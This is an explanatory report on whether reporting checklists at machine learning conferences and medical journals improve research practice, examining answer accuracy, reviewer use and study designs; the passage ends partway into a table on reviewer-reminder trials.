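# Do reporting checklists at machine learning venues change research practice?

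## What is a reporting checklist, and what would it mean for one to work?

A reporting checklist is a list of questions that authors answer about whether their paper contains certain information. Medical journals have used such lists since the 1990s, and the main machine learning conferences began adopting them in 2018. A typical list covers the code and data behind the results, the computing resources used, the uncertainty in the reported numbers, the limitations of the work and its possible harms. Organisers hope that authors who have to answer will report more, and perhaps run better experiments. Proposals to make AI developers report how they tested their models for dangerous abilities rest on much the same hope.

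### How a conference reviews a paper

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, while most other sciences use journals. The largest conference is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. It received 6,743 submissions in 2019 and accepted 21.1% of them, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), the organisers' own account of that year's reforms.

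Authors upload an anonymous PDF by a fixed deadline. Before review, the organisers reject papers that break the formal rules, for example by running over the page limit or revealing who wrote them (desk rejection). Other researchers in the field review the remaining papers, and neither side knows the other's names (double-blind review). ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, aims for three reviews per paper. The authors respond to the reviews, the reviewers discuss the response, and an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, considers the reviews, response and discussion and recommends a decision. If the paper is accepted, the authors upload a final, "camera-ready" version.

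Reviewers work on a tight schedule. For ICLR 2027 (the International Conference on Learning Representations), papers were due on 16 September 2026 and reviews came out on 29 October. Anyone with three or more submissions has to review at least six papers in that window. ICLR does not require reviewers to read appendices, and NeurIPS (2026) lets reviewers decide whether to open the supplementary material. Reviewers therefore judge an experiment mostly from the authors' description of it, as does nearly everyone who reads the paper later.

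### Which details a reader needs

Researchers train a model by running a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. In a typical paper, they propose a new way to do this, measure the trained model on a benchmark (a shared test for comparing methods) and report a higher score than older methods reached. To check that claim, someone else has to repeat the work, which can be impossible without three details that authors often leave out.

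One detail to report is the random seed, the integer that starts the program's random number generator. Training involves chance because the program fills the model with random starting numbers and shuffles the examples. With another seed, the same method ends at a somewhat different score. If a team ran one seed and does not say so, a second team that gets a lower score cannot tell whether the claim was wrong or the first team was lucky.

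Another detail to report is the data split. Researchers divide their data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model during development, and a test set for the final score. A team trying to reproduce the result without knowing which examples were in each set ends up testing on different examples. It also cannot rule out that some test examples were used in training, which would inflate the score.

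A hyperparameter search can also make a method look better than it is. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model's numbers change at each training step. In a search, researchers try many settings and keep the best. Suppose that two methods are equally good and that the settings make no real difference, so scores scatter around the same average with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of 100 tries would then lie about 1.25 points above the average, and the best of 3 only about 0.4 points above it. Researchers who give their own method 100 tries and the older method 3, and who report the best test score of each, would therefore show a gain of about 0.8 points even though neither method is better. Choosing settings on the validation set removes this false gain, but a method that got more tuning still has an unfair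 advantage.

Pineau and colleagues cite several studies in which new methods often did no better than old ones once researchers searched the hyperparameters more thoroughly or changed the random starting numbers (seeds). Conference organisers have written checklist questions to address these problems. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asks authors whether they state how many values they tried for each hyperparameter, how they set seeds and how many runs they used for each result. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, the North American computational linguistics conference, asked for details of the data splits and the bounds of the hyperparameter search.

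In this report, "reproducibility" means that independent people who follow a paper's documentation reach the same conclusions. Pineau and colleagues use a narrower sense, in which a second team repeats the experiment with the same data and analytical tools.

### From medical journals to machine learning conferences

In 1996 a group of trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors published CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). It is a reporting guideline, a published standard for what a type of study must report. CONSORT covers randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. Many medical journals endorsed it, meaning that they told authors to follow it but did not necessarily check whether they had. Researchers have been measuring its effects ever since. In 2013 the Nature journals began to require a checklist from life science authors,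 and Pineau and colleagues name that checklist as a major influence on their own.

The Pineau checklist dates from late 2018. *On Reproducible AI* (Gundersen, Gil and Aha, 2018) proposed a separate one for AAAI's publications. NeurIPS tried out the Pineau checklist on the final versions of its 2018 papers, due in January 2019, and used the feedback to clarify the wording and cut some redundant questions. For the 2019 conference, NeurIPS made the form compulsory at submission in May and again with the final version in October. Authors answered each question with Yes, No or not applicable and could add a comment.

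NeurIPS widened the form two years later. It had required a statement on each paper's broader impact in 2020, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, folded that subject and research ethics into a single list. They also moved the list into the paper template so that authors would notice it while still writing. Justifying each answer was optional that year. They encouraged authors to publish the form if their paper was accepted, but did not require it.

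Other venues borrowed the idea and then went their own ways:

- **The ACL conferences** (Association for Computational Linguistics), which cover research on language, have gone about as far as NeurIPS. One of them, EMNLP, adapted the Pineau checklist in 2020. The current list comes from the organisers of NAACL 2022, who drew largely on the NeurIPS 2021 form. ACL Rolling Review, the conferences' shared reviewing service, desk-rejects submissions whose authors systematically give neither a section number nor a reason. In *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, the service announced that the answers of accepted papers would become public, and it warned that misleading answers can also lead to desk rejection.
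- **AAAI** has authors answer its list with Yes, partial, No or NA, though some questions allow only Yes or No.
- **IJCAI**, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, has moved the burden to reviewers. IJCAI (2020) asked authors to answer a checklist for the 2021 conference. Under the present rules, in IJCAI's *Reproducibility*, reviewers grade each paper as convincing, credible or irreproducible. Authors may consult the list but need not submit it.
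- **ICML** adapted the Pineau checklist in 2020. By 2024 ICML had turned the NeurIPS list into guidelines against which authors check their own papers. Its 2026 author instructions contain no checklist, although the organisers do count available code in a paper's favour.
- **ICLR** strongly encourages a one-paragraph statement that points readers to whatever in the paper, appendix or code will help them reproduce the results. It is optional. A statement on the use of AI is compulsory.

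### What NeurIPS requires now

The 2026 NeurIPS template has 16 questions. Eight concern the science: limitations, proofs, access to code and data, training details, statistical significance, computing resources, whether the abstract matches the results, and whether others could reproduce the main experiments. Seven cover ethics, social impact, safeguards against misuse, licences, the documentation of new datasets or models, and research participants. The last covers the use of large language models in the method.

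Authors answer each question Yes, No or N/A and justify the answer in one or two sentences, even for N/A. If they answer Yes, they should name the section where a reader can find the material. NeurIPS desk-rejects papers that lack the checklist. Reviewers, area chairs and ethics reviewers see the answers, and the final version of the checklist appears with the published paper.

The penalty, then, is for omitting the checklist, and authors risk much less by what they write in it. NeurIPS tells them that answering No is generally not grounds for rejection if they give a proper reason, and it bars reviewers from rejecting a paper merely because the code is missing, unless code is central to the contribution. As two partial exceptions, the organisers warn that reviewers will look unfavourably on a No about whether the claims match the results, or about whether the paper gives enough information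 to reproduce its experiments. The leniency is deliberate, since authors who expected punishment for a No would have good reason to write Yes. It also allows a team to answer just to satisfy the form, without changing the paper or the research, which people call box-ticking.

On the form, N/A can mean either that a question does not apply or that the information is not available. Only the second is a gap in the paper, so anyone counting answers needs to read the written justifications to tell the two apart.

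### One question, from the form to the experiment

In Question 7, NeurIPS asks whether the paper reports error bars (the marks on a chart or the "±" in a table that show how much a result might vary) or other suitable information on statistical significance. In the notes to the question, it asks authors to state what source of variation the bars capture, such as a new seed or split, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

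Take an invented case. A team trains its new method once and scores 80.9%. The older method, also trained once, scores 80.1%. The draft paper claims a gain of 0.8 points. Then the team reaches question 7, has nothing to report, and decides to train each method with five seeds:

| | Scores over five seeds | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 80.9, 79.8, 80.6, 79.5, 80.2 | 80.2 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
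| Older method | 80.1, 80.4, 79.6, 80.7, 79.7 | 80.1 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The standard deviation, s = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)], measures how far single runs scatter around their mean x̄. The standard error, s/√n, measures how uncertain that mean is after n runs. The gain is now 0.1 points with a standard error of √(0.25² + 0.21²), or about 0.33, so the team no longer has evidence that its method is better. In this case, answering a question on a form changed the experiment and removed a false claim from the literature.

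The team needed ten training runs instead of the two it had planned, which is easy with a small model but infeasible with one that takes weeks to train. NeurIPS gives the amount of computing required as an example of a good reason to answer No on its checklist.

Most authors can meet a requirement for error bars without running more experiments. A team that has already run five seeds can add the bars in an afternoon, which improves the paper but doesn't change the experiment. A team with a single run can calculate an interval from its score and the number of test questions. For a score of 80% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points. ACL Rolling Review lists this type of interval among the acceptable methods. It is statistically valid, but it only describes how the score might vary with different test questions, not with a different seed.

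A paper can answer Yes to question 7 and still include experiments without error bars, which a count of Yes answers would not show. For example, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) answered Yes for *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, a study of the inner workings of language models. They explained that an appendix covers the significance of their main results, and that their other experiments have no error bars because the large samples imply significance. NeurIPS allows this because it asks for error bars or significance tests only on the experiments that support the main claims.

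The timing of a checklist probably matters more than its wording. Authors who first open the form on the night of the deadline can edit a table, but they don't have time to train eight more models. McGill University, which hosts the original checklist, recommends that conferences collect a first version earlier, for instance with the abstract a week before the paper. ACL Rolling Review urges authors to read the questions early because doing so is likely to improve how they do the research. That effect is reasonable to expect, but it would have to be measured.

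### Four meanings of "it works"

People who say that a checklist works may have any of four outcomes in mind, and each calls for a different measurement.

| Outcome | What an investigator compares | In the case of error bars |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | The authors' answers with the text of their paper | Authors answer Yes, and the bars are there |
| Fuller reporting | Papers written with and without a checklist | More papers contain error bars |
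| Better-conducted research | Experiments done with and without a checklist | More teams run several seeds |
| Results that reproduce | The published result with what independent people find | Another team finds the same gain |

Success at one does not establish success at the next. Authors could answer every question truthfully without changing their practice, because those who always reported error bars would write Yes and the others would write No. Inaccurate answers can also make a paper look worse than it is. Patrawala and colleagues answered No on open code and explained that they saw no need to release it, yet a footnote on their first page links to the code.

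The usual measure of fuller reporting is completeness of reporting, the share of required items that a paper contains, as judged by someone other than its authors. A complete paper can still describe a bad experiment. If a team reports that it trained one model with one seed and tuned it on the test set, readers can see the weakness, but the result is no stronger. Pineau and colleagues list reasons why machine learning results fail to reproduce. Disclosure can fix some of these, such as missing code, missing data and vague descriptions. Others, such as wrong statistics, selective reporting and claims that go beyond the evidence, are faults in the work itself or in how its authors interpret it.

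The last step is uncertain in both directions. A careful study may rest on hospital records that no outsider can see, while a careless one may come with code that has a bug but still prints the published number for everyone who runs it. Pineau and colleagues heard the second point raised as an objection to sharing code. They granted that shared code can contain mistakes, but answered that sharing it makes them much easier to find.

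After the first compulsory year, they wrote that they had no conclusive evidence that the checklist affected the quality of papers. Their open questions included how accurate the answers are, what authors gain from completing the checklist, and whether it measurably improves the final paper.

### How to tell whether a checklist caused a change

The simplest design is a before-and-after comparison, which counts how many papers from one venue contain each checklist item in the years before and after the checklist was introduced. This can show that reporting rose, but not why. NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2019 together with a policy on sharing code and a public challenge to reproduce accepted papers, while submissions grew by nearly 40%. Any of these changes, or a general trend towards openness, could have affected the counts.

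Comparing a venue that has a checklist with similar venues that don't helps separate the checklist's effect from the general trend. Suppose the share of papers with error bars rose from 40% to 60% at a conference with a checklist, and from 40% to 55% at one without. The checklist would then explain at most 5 points of the rise. This method assumes that reporting would have changed by the same amount at both venues without the checklist. That assumption is shaky in machine learning, because the same people submit to all of these conferences and take their habits with them, and because ICML and EMNLP adapted the NeurIPS list within about a year. If a checklist also improves reporting at the comparison venue, the method could understate or miss its effect.

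In a randomised trial, the organisers decide by chance which authors have to complete the checklist. The two groups then differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference too large to be chance is an effect of the requirement. The trial tests only what the organisers varied and measured. If they assign authors at submission, when the experiments are over, they can learn whether the checklist makes authors add missing details, but almost nothing about how it affects the research itself. A conference could run such a trial. In 2014 the NeurIPS chairs had two separate groups of reviewers assess the same 10% of submissions, and NeurIPS still runs randomised experiments on its review process.

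## Do authors' answers match what their papers say?

Researchers can verify a Yes on a checklist only by looking in the paper for what the authors said was there. Few have done this, and they checked either a single question or a handful of papers. Most of the evidence comes from the answers alone. Researchers can collect thousands of these and look for patterns that careful authors would be unlikely to produce.

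Two early datasets contain authors' checklist answers. Pineau and colleagues analysed the forms from NeurIPS 2019. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) did the same in *Reproducibility in NLP* for four conferences on language processing: EMNLP 2020, EMNLP 2021, NAACL 2021 and ACL 2021. Of 13,655 submissions, they kept the 10,405 that were not withdrawn or desk-rejected. Each form had 17 or 18 items, and 62.7% of all answers were Yes. The data did not include titles or authors' names, so the team could not look up the papers.

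### Code and error bars at NeurIPS 2019

About 40% of NeurIPS authors said they had supplied code with their submission. The organisers also asked reviewers whether there was any code. For 71.5% of the submissions whose authors reported code, at least one reviewer said yes.

The other 28.5% of claims may still have been true. NeurIPS did not expect reviewers to use the code in judging a paper, and a reviewer who never opened the supplementary files could easily miss it. Authors may also have understood the question differently. NeurIPS asked for code only from accepted papers, and only by the final version, so a team that planned to release its code later might have answered Yes in good faith. Magnusson and colleagues found from authors' comments on their forms that teams planning to release code or data on acceptance were confused about how to answer, with some choosing Yes, some No and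 some N/A.

A confirmed claim is also weaker evidence than it seems. The checklist asked for a link to the code and a list of all the other software it needs, but a claim counted as confirmed if just one reviewer said that some code was there.

Magnusson and colleagues used the 71.5% to correct their own figures. In their data, 45.9% of submissions claimed to link to code, and they estimated that the true share might be 32.8%. This estimate assumes that every unconfirmed claim is false and that authors at language conferences misreport as often as those at NeurIPS. The true share is probably between 32.8% and 45.9%.

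Some of the answers on statistics also seem to conflict with each other. For 87% of NeurIPS submissions, authors said that they clearly defined the measures or statistics behind their results, and for 36%, they said that error bars were not applicable. At least 23% of submissions (87 + 36 − 100) must therefore have reported some measured quantity while their authors said that error bars did not apply to it. Theory papers can't explain much of this overlap, since authors gave theory as the main subject of only 9% of submissions.

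Some of these authors may have had a good reason to answer N/A, such as an algorithm that gives the same output every time. But a team that had no error bars because it trained its model only once should have answered No. N/A is a more comfortable answer because it doesn't admit to leaving anything out. Magnusson and colleagues also found the opposite mistake, with authors answering No when the item did not apply to their work. Finding out which mistake is more common would require reading the papers.

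### Submissions that answered Yes to everything

To truthfully answer Yes to every item on the language conferences' form, a team would have to collect new data, describe how it did so, put the data online, link to its code, search over hyperparameters, and report running times, model sizes and summary statistics. Some papers do all of this, but they should be rare. Magnusson and colleagues found 664 submissions with a Yes for every item, or 6.4% of the total.

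| Conference | All-Yes submissions | Share of submissions | Acceptance rate against the conference average |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 134 | 4.5% | 9.9 points lower |
| EMNLP 2021 | 238 | 7.3% | 6.7 points lower |
| NAACL 2021 | 79 | 6.4% | 3.3 points lower |
| ACL 2021 | 213 | 7.3% | 8.2 points lower |

Submissions with more Yes answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with Yes for every answer had an acceptance rate about 7 percentage points below average across the four conferences. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, although the gap at NAACL alone could be due to chance. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these authors answered without considering the questions. Authors could not submit a paper without completing the form, and giving the same answer to every question was the closest they could get to skipping it.

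NAACL let authors skip the checklist, and 89 submissions (7.2%) had every item blank. Their acceptance rate was 24.1 percentage points below average. This makes the box-ticking explanation more plausible, because it suggests that authors who skip the checklist also tend to write weaker papers.

But carelessness may not explain the whole acceptance gap for all-Yes forms. These forms include a Yes to the item on new data, and submissions with new data had an acceptance rate 5.1 points lower than the rest. Their rate was roughly 3 points below the overall average, which could account for over a third of the gap. A low acceptance rate also doesn't show that any particular answer is false, since authors may describe a weak paper accurately.

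One item on the form served as an attention check. It asked whether the paper describes its model or algorithm, which nearly every paper does, and 96.3% of authors answered Yes. The item can detect authors who tick No or N/A for every item, but not those who tick Yes for every item.

All-Yes forms were much rarer in the next large collection. ACL (2023) published authors' checklists as an appendix to each accepted paper, and *ConfReady* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2025) gathered 1,975 papers from that conference. Only 23 had Yes for every answer. There were other signs of neglect: 34 papers had no checklist, 114 had a blank one, and 53 had answers that named no section. It's hard to say whether authors had become more careful, because by then the form included questions about human annotators, which don't apply to many papers, and the collection excludes rejected papers.

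### The EMNLP 2025 checklists

EMNLP 2025 also published its checklists, and in August 2026 researchers released a dataset of 3,214 of them. Of these, 1,809 came from the main conference and 1,405 from Findings, a second tier for papers with a narrower contribution or a less thorough evaluation. Each form has 23 boxes. Five are headings, such as whether the authors ran computational experiments, and 18 are questions under those headings. The study's total of 73,922 answers includes all 23 boxes on every form.

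The forms are PDFs, which made them hard for software to read. An early version of the researchers' software misread tick marks and lost justifications, and was only about 75% accurate on 30 papers. In the final version, a language model took the justifications from the text of each form and read the boxes from an image of each page. The researchers checked the output for 71 papers by hand and found three errors in 2,911 items. The extraction therefore seems reliable, but their interpretation of the answers is more debatable.

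In the main conference, 57.8% of answers were Yes, 11.3% No and 30.9% N/A. The researchers report by far the lowest compliance on the questions about human participants. But they count only Yes as compliance, and a team that recruited nobody should answer N/A to all of those questions.

#### Reasons given for a No

ACL conferences ask authors who answer No to justify it. The researchers counted the words in the justifications for 2,074 No answers from the main conference, all under headings to which the authors had answered Yes. Of these justifications, 213 were empty and 721 had between one and ten words. The researchers classed both groups as failures and reported a failure rate of 44.9%, though their counts give 45.0%. The rate in Findings was 44.6%.

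Word count is a crude measure of a justification's quality. In one of the study's examples, a team answered No when asked whether it had discussed the licences of its materials, and explained: "The artifacts are used with their original license." That answer is reasonable, but it counts as a failure because it has only eight words. Another team, asked whether it had described its use of AI assistants, said that it had used tools such as Grammarly only for small grammar corrections. That answer is no more informative, but it passes because it has 11 words. The researchers acknowledge that ten words can be enough. Only the empty justifications, about 10% of the total, are certain failures.

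Some of the short answers are also truthful but entered under the wrong option. The study's example of a brief justification, "Not applicable to our work", suggests that the authors should have chosen N/A.

An honest No is a correct use of the form. Both the NeurIPS form and ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research Checklist* (2024) allow it. A team that admits it did not report its computing budget gives readers accurate information about the paper.

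#### Answers that contradict each other

Some authors contradicted themselves by answering No to a heading and Yes to a question beneath it. A team might say, for example, that it neither used nor created any datasets, code or models, and then say that it had documented them. The body of the study reports at least one such contradiction in 281 main-conference papers (15.5%) and in 18.1% of Findings papers. More than half of the 281 papers had one under the heading on datasets, code and models.

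The abstract's figure of 6% of all checklists can't be right, because 281 out of 3,214 is 8.7% even if no Findings paper contradicted itself. Combining the rates for the two tiers gives about 17%. The 6% might be a share of a smaller unit, such as individual answers, but the study's counts support the higher figure.

When two answers contradict each other, one must be wrong, but the paper itself may lack nothing. In many cases the wrong answer is probably the one given for the heading, since authors who say they documented a dataset presumably have one. The software may also have created some contradictions. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that Jung, So and colleagues (2026) published with a later ACL paper, an empty box means that the authors did not respond, but the EMNLP dataset has only Yes, No and N/A. If EMNLP authors could also leave a heading blank, the software must have recorded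 the blank as one of those three answers, and recording it as No would make a consistent form look contradictory.

#### The question about risks

Every author must say whether the paper discusses potential risks of the work. The researchers report that 53% of authors dismissed such risks, which they call surface compliance with research ethics. That figure appears to combine No and N/A answers, because they counted only 223 No answers (justified or not) to this question in the main conference, about 12% of its papers.

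They also read more into a No than authors meant. The question is whether the paper discusses risks, so authors who answer No are admitting that it doesn't, not claiming that there are none. The criticism is fairer for authors who chose N/A, because ACL lists this question as mandatory for all submissions. It is also fair for the 17.1% of No answers that had no explanation, the highest rate for any question.

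The researchers found that some authors who answered Yes cited their limitations section as a discussion of risks, although it covered only technical shortcomings and not who might be harmed. The share of papers that discuss risks could therefore be lower than the share of Yes answers.

#### The untested majority

The researchers did not systematically check whether the Yes answers were true. They linked the answers to the sections that authors cited, which is the hard part of such a check, but left reading those sections to later work. They also measured how often authors cited the same sections, by dividing the number of references in each form by the number of distinct sections cited. The median ratio was 2.25, and 132 forms had a ratio above 4. In the worst form, the authors made more than 40 references to fewer than five sections.

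The researchers see this as lazy pointing, and it makes an answer harder to verify. But a paper with one long section on its experiments would get a high score even if every answer were correct.

Authors can revise a paper after they complete the form, so in any future check of this dataset, an answer that doesn't match the published text may have matched the submission. The forms also may not show how authors behave when they know the public will read their answers. ACL Rolling Review told authors on 11 June 2025 that their answers would be public, when they were already planning to send their reviewed papers to EMNLP, so some may have filled in the form before they knew.

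### Comparing the form with the paper in medicine

Medical researchers have directly compared checklist answers with the papers, but only in a very small sample. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported?*, randomly selected 12 randomised trials from *Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLoS One*, three journals that require a CONSORT checklist and publish the authors' original copy alongside the paper.

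Six of the 12 teams had filled in the wrong checklist. CONSORT has separate versions for certain designs, such as cluster trials, in which researchers randomise whole groups (for example, clinics) instead of individual patients. These six trials needed one of those versions, but none of the teams had used one, although all of them had been available for years.

For the other six trials, Blanco and colleagues compared the checklist with the paper on six items that readers need to judge whether a trial is biased. All six items matched in only one paper. The worst problems were in how the teams had randomised patients and concealed the assignments.

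A doctor who knows which treatment the next patient will get can decide whom to enrol accordingly, so a trial report should explain how the team kept the assignment hidden until the patient was in the trial. One team claimed on its checklist to have done this. Its paper said that the researchers made a card for each possible order of the test conditions and blindly picked one for each participant. Readers can't tell from this whether the team always drew the card before treatment began, or what stopped anyone from knowing the result in advance.

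That paper's authors may well have believed their answer was true. Blanco and colleagues think many mismatches arise because authors misunderstand an item or how much detail it requires. They give the example of the item on blinding, which covers who was unaware of the treatment assignments. It begins with "If done", so authors whose trial had no blinding may think they have nothing to report.

Mismatches appeared in five of only six papers, so the true rate in these journals could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100% (a 95% confidence interval). The standard was also strict. Blanco and colleagues marked an item as only partly consistent if the information was in the paper but not at the location given in the checklist, and editing after submission can move a passage to another page. Still, the card example shows that authors can tick an item and write something on the subject but leave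 out the part that matters. Counting empty boxes or contradictions would not detect this error.

### When language models fill in the form

Language models could make this type of comparison much less work, because they can read thousands of papers and answer the same questions as the authors. Galarnyk and colleagues tried this on 93 long papers from ACL 2023, using three models released in 2024. The models' answers matched the authors' 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and how the researchers supplied the paper.

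The models' and authors' answers differed most on the question that asks for the number of model parameters, the total computing budget and the hardware. Authors often answered Yes when the paper reported only some of these, while the models' answers tended to be No unless it reported all three. The models' answers are closer to the question's wording, and the authors' mistake resembles the one in the concealment example.

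That doesn't mean that authors were wrong in 18% to 27% of cases. Galarnyk and colleagues scored the models against the authors' answers, so a model lost marks whenever it correctly rejected a false Yes. The models also made mistakes. The paper prints four disagreements over the three-part question. In one, the model justified its No by saying that the text did not cover the hyperparameter search, which is the subject of the next question on the form.

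Wielinga's bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers* (2026), used human annotators as the standard instead. Five people completed the NeurIPS checklist for about 80 papers from the 2024 conference. Gemini 3.0 Flash did the same, after Wielinga removed the authors' own checklists so their answers would not influence the model. It did well on questions about experimental details and proofs, which usually have their own sections. It agreed with the annotators only about 65% of the time on broader impacts, and only 47% of the time on licences.

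Many of the model's errors on broader impacts occurred because it tended to answer No when a paper had no section with that title, even if the authors discussed social effects elsewhere. It also missed error bars and computing details in supplementary files that it had not received. The annotators also agreed with each other less on the more subjective questions, so part of the apparent inaccuracy in authors' answers to those questions may be ordinary disagreement about what counts as a Yes.

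Authors can also use a model to complete the form. Galarnyk and colleagues built ConfReady, which drafts an answer and a justification for most questions and requires authors to review each section before exporting the result. In 2024, NeurIPS tested an assistant that comments on authors' answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports that most authors who used it found it helpful, but that a notable share ran into inaccuracies and that authors could manipulate it into being more lenient.

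If such tools spread, blank justifications and contradictory answers will probably become less common, because a model can easily produce a full sentence and a section number for every box. The forms would then score much better on the measures used for EMNLP 2025, even if authors changed nothing in their papers.

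## Do reviewers use the answers?

Reviewers are well placed to catch a false or empty answer because they see both the form and the paper while the authors can still make changes. Conferences mostly let them decide whether to try. For the 2025 conference, NeurIPS told reviewers to "feel free to use" the checklist when preparing a review. Medical journals have been just as relaxed. In a 2012 survey, *Are Peer Reviewers Encouraged to Use Reporting Guidelines?*, only 46% of 41 sets of reviewer instructions on health journals' websites mentioned reporting guidelines.

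### What reviewers said about the checklist

NeurIPS asked its 2019 reviewers whether the checklist answers were useful for evaluating the submission, and 34% said yes. Pineau and colleagues considered this encouraging. Reviewers for NAACL and ACL 2021 answered almost the same question and seemed much more positive. Magnusson and colleagues report that 17.0% found the answers very useful, 59.9% somewhat useful and 23.2% not useful.

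The answer options probably explain much of the difference. NeurIPS reviewers could say that they had not read the checklist. The language conferences offered only three grades of usefulness, so a reviewer who had barely looked at the form still had to pick one, and "somewhat useful" is an easy choice for someone with no strong opinion. The comparison therefore depends on whether "somewhat useful" counts as a positive answer. If it does, 77% of the language reviewers were positive, against 34% of the NeurIPS reviewers. If only "very useful" counts, the share of positive language reviewers falls to 17%.

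The 2021 percentages may also describe papers rather than individual reviewers. Magnusson and colleagues combined the answers of each paper's reviewers by majority vote, which tends to inflate the most popular answer. If each paper had three reviewers who answered independently, and half of all reviewers said "somewhat useful", a quarter "very useful" and a quarter "not useful", then about 62% of the papers with a majority would be counted as "somewhat useful".

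Some authors' comments suggest why the checklist did not help. When most of a paper's reviewers had found it not useful, the authors sometimes explained that they had trained no models or had taken their hyperparameters from earlier work. In the track for linguistic theory, cognitive modelling and psycholinguistics, authors answered N/A to 33.7% of items, 14.6 percentage points more than across all tracks. NeurIPS also receives very different kinds of paper, and its *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) have authors label their submission as, for example, theory or negative results, and give reviewers separate guidance for each type.

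### Who opened the code

For code, there is better evidence of what reviewers did than opinions about usefulness, because NeurIPS asked its 2019 reviewers whether they had looked at it. In 5,298 reviews, the reviewer said the authors had supplied code. The reviewer had looked at it in 2,255 of these (43%) and found it useful in 1,315 (25%).

Pineau and colleagues were pleasantly surprised that so many reviewers engaged with the code, since the conference did not expect them to. They also point to 3,881 reviews in which the reviewer wanted code but had none. Most reviewers who had code did not open it, so that number probably overstates how many would have used it. Magnusson and colleagues cite figures from ICML 2019, where 18.3% of surveyed reviewers had been able to look at code and found it useful.

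These figures put an upper limit on how much checking reviewers can have done. Without opening the files, for example, a reviewer can't normally confirm that the authors listed the other software their code needs.

### Why papers with more Yes answers do better

At the four language conferences, submissions with more Yes answers generally had higher acceptance rates. Magnusson and colleagues grouped submissions by their number of Yes answers and fitted a straight line to the groups' acceptance rates. The line accounted for 53% of the variation (r² = 0.53) with all conferences pooled, and for 22% to 46% at single conferences. These percentages make the link look stronger than it is for individual papers, because most of the differences between papers cancel out in group averages. The link is slight for single answers. The acceptance rate was 0.9 points above average for a Yes, 0.7 points below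 for a No and 1.1 points below for an N/A.

The NeurIPS 2019 data show a similar pattern. For many questions, a Yes answer was associated with a higher acceptance rate, and there was no question for which a No answer was.

The data don't show that the checklist improved papers, because nearly all of these authors had to complete it. We can compare authors who gave different answers, but we have almost no evidence of what the same authors would have written without a checklist. The data also don't necessarily show that reviewers rewarded authors for answering Yes.

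In the second case, the same pattern would appear even if no reviewer read the checklist. Suppose a conference receives 500 strong submissions and 500 weak ones, and reviewers accept 40% of the strong papers and 20% of the weak ones, regardless of the checklist answers. Strong teams tend to report more, so 80% of the strong papers include error bars, compared with 40% of the weak ones.

| | Answered Yes | Accepted | Answered No | Accepted |
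|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong papers | 400 | 160 | 100 | 40 |
| Weak papers | 200 | 40 | 300 | 60 |
| All papers | 600 | 200 (33%) | 400 | 100 (25%) |

Papers with a Yes answer had an acceptance rate 8 percentage points higher, although the answer did not affect any decision. Pineau and colleagues similarly warn that a paper's topic and reviewers' expectations could be hidden causes in their own data.

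Magnusson and colleagues take the low acceptance rate of papers with all-Yes forms as a sign that reviewers judged the paper and not the form. It is reasonable evidence that reviewers didn't simply count Yes answers, since those papers should then have done best. But reviewers might still have given some credit for a Yes until the form became implausible, or the all-Yes papers might have done even worse without their forms.

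Reviewers for NAACL and ACL also rated how reproducible each paper seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Submissions whose authors said they linked to code scored 0.30 points higher than those whose authors said they did not, the widest gap for any item. Reviewers may well have been responding to the code, since they had to judge whether other researchers could reproduce or verify the results. They may also have been responding to other qualities of papers that come with code. Reviewers were estimating reproducibility rather than testing it, and their ratings seem to have had little effect on the final decision, because acceptance rates were nearly the same with and without linked code.

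At NeurIPS, reviewers gave higher overall scores to submissions whose authors reported code. Pineau and colleagues found a p-value below 10⁻⁸, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference, though, and with thousands of submissions even a small difference can produce a tiny p-value.

NeurIPS reviewers who found the checklist useful also gave higher scores. Pineau and colleagues suggest that the checklist therefore benefits both reviewers and authors. But well-documented papers may equally come with completed checklists that are easy to use, and reviewers may like both. Reviewers who had read the checklist were more confident in their assessments than those who hadn't, even if they found it useless, perhaps because careful reviewers read more of everything.

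A conference could test whether the answers sway reviewers by hiding the answers from a random half of each paper's reviewers and comparing the two groups' scores.

### Emailing reviewers a short checklist

Medical journals have run experiments on a related question, whether papers report more when someone asks reviewers to check. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest, a pair of randomised trials. One, CONSORT-PR, covered papers with the main results of a clinical trial and ran at seven journals: *The BMJ*, *BMJ Open*, *Heart*, *PLOS Medicine*, *PLOS ONE*, the *British Journal of Sports Medicine* and the *British Journal of Ophthalmology*. The other, SPIRIT-PR, ran at *BMJ Open* and covered trial protocols, the plans that researchers write before a trial. SPIRIT is the reporting guideline for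 protocols.

Speich and colleagues randomly assigned each paper to one of two groups when its first reviewer agreed to review it. In one group, reviewers got only the journal's usual instructions. In the other, the editorial office also emailed them a list of ten items that authors often report badly, with a short explanation of each, and asked them to check for these items and request any that were missing. The CONSORT email covered, among other things, how the researchers chose the sample size, who was blinded, what harms occurred and who paid for the study. Two assessors who did not know each paper's group then counted the adequately reported items in the published version.

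| | CONSORT-PR | SPIRIT-PR |
|---|---|---|
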